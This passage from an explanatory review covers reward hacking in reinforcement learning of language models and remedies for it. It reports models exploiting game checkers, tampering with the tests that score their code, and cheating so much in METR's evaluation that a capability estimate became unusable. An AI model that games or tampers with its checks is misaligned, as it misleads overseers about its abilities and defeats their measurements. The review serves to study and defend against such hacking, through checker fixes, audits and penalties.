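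In separate experiments with fewer models, exploitation generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it made it less common but did not eliminate it, while telling the model that its existence depended on winning made little difference. When a model kept its memory over ten games, it often needed several games to find an exploit, but after using one it nearly always did so again.

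These experiments tested finished models, so the repetition comes from the model's memory of earlier games rather than from training. RL in an environment with the same flaws would also reinforce each successful exploit. The rates also depend on a broad definition that counts opening the hidden solution as an exploit even if the prompt states only the rules of the game and doesn't mention files.

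Exploits also occur in large-scale training. Helff and colleagues cite several reports of models interfering with the tests that scored their code, including Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) links such hacking to broader misalignment, which would extend the problem well beyond the tasks where it began.

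Arunkumar and colleagues measured a narrow form of this spread by testing the model that had learned to name too many features on real access policies it hadn't seen in training. It still named nearly every feature. Because more features matter in these policies, the habit gave it the highest overall score of any model tested, 0.779, even though its precision tied for the lowest. The problem would not have been visible from the overall score alone.

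RL can also amplify exploits that models learned during earlier fine-tuning, as in work by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) that Moya and colleagues cite. Developers therefore have reason to check their fine-tuning examples, as well as their environments, for exploits.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Tests of finished models often use the same kind of automatic scoring as training, so exploits can make the results hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

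| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding the runs meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. R&D World gives a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle estimate and quotes METR's view that none of the three is a robust measurement.

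The usual rule of counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and there is no way to tell from the score. The result is good evidence that cheating can make a capability test nearly useless. But METR tested only the finished model, so the result doesn't establish that training on faulty checkers caused the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

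### Better checks

The most direct remedy is to fix the checker. Renaming the trains removed the shortcut in Helff and colleagues' experiment, and penalising extra features would deal with padded explanations. For agents, developers can run the scoring program where the agent can't access it, which prevents tampering without anyone having to judge the agent's behaviour.

These fixes require someone to know about the flaw. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the checker before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see whether it accepts something it shouldn't. Arunkumar and colleagues' comparison of good and bad explanations serves the same purpose. Such searches are worthwhile even for established benchmarks. An audit by Rajan (2026), cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, accepted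 at least one incorrect solution.

Held-out tests can reveal exploits that appear later. A program that has memorised the answers to five tests that count towards the reward will pass all five but fail most others, so a growing gap between the two pass rates is a warning. Developers have to keep the held-out results out of the reward, or the policy will start to optimise for those tests too.

Detecting when a checker accepts wrong responses requires some source of information besides the checker. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same checker, one where every accepted response is correct and another where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same responses, scores and gradients, and a monitor that relies on these records alone can't tell the situations apart. This result doesn't apply to a person who reads the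 responses, because they bring their own knowledge of what is correct.

Moya and colleagues call such a judgement an *audit*, and use audits to correct training. If $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the hacks that audits have found, their method adds this correction to each update:

$$-\lambda\, P_\perp \nabla_\theta\, p_{H_A}$$

The gradient with a minus sign points towards fewer hacks. $P_\perp$ removes the part of it that would speed up or slow down the growth in accepted responses. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. These audits were always right. Auditing real code or long agentic rollouts takes far more work, and the auditor may make mistakes.

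### A second score beside the checker

When the task rewards the wrong thing, a stricter checker doesn't help. The reward has to cover what the checker leaves out, which developers can do by adding a score from a preference model or a judge. This uses more computation and gives the policy a second score to exploit.

Yoon and colleagues tried CALIF, a supplement that takes fewer resources. It measures how likely the response would be under the reference policy if the prompt contained the question without the constraint. Five stray digits are a very unlikely answer to a question, so they score low. Rewarding this likelihood without limit taught models to write predictable, repetitive text. CALIF therefore sets an acceptable range, based on the reference policy's own responses with and without the constraint. A response in this range gets a small bonus for meeting constraints, and one above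 the range gets no reward.

Averaged over the same five model configurations, CALIF met 34.6% of constraints and scored 4.59 for quality, while models trained on the checker alone met 44.9% and scored 2.96. Some of the apparent gain from training on the checker alone therefore came from responses that neglected the question. CALIF's main limitation is that it assumes the reference policy already answers well.

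### Whether one remedy works for both

Ackermann and colleagues propose a single method for learned and programmed rewards. Their idea is that a scoring error is often a narrow peak: a small change in the response, such as an extra bracket, greatly raises the score although the quality hardly changes. To steer training away from such peaks, they subtract a penalty for steep slopes:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

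where $J$ is the average reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They estimate its effect by computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small change to the parameters. This adds about 0.09 seconds to an update, while generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

The method may also explain why most of the gain in Ackermann's previous work on reweighting preference labels seemed to come from moving the KL reference to the latest policy. The new paper finds that training for long enough between these moves also leads to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

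The table compares the gradient penalty with a KL penalty. The first row shows win rates against reference responses, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics.

| Source of the reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 3-billion-parameter policy | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
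| Rule-based check, 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty did best in all three settings, but its largest gains were with learned scorers. The rule-based experiment also didn't test a checker that accepts wrong answers. In that experiment, the policy optimized a separate formatting reward too heavily, and in a related experiment, it improved on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones.

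An exploit of a pass-or-fail checker can be a flat optimum rather than a narrow peak. If the policy uses an exploit that always works, every response gets a reward of 1 and the gradient is zero, so the gradient penalty disappears. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect solutions, although they didn't see this in their experiments. In a small bandit experiment, Moya and colleagues saw hacks increase with a gradient penalty and decrease with their audit-based correction.

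The gradient penalty is therefore a promising replacement for the KL penalty when a network supplies the reward, but it can't be relied on to remove an exploit when a program supplies it. New judgements of the current policy's responses can help in both cases, as preference labels in RLHF or as audits of the responses the checker has accepted in verifiable-reward training.
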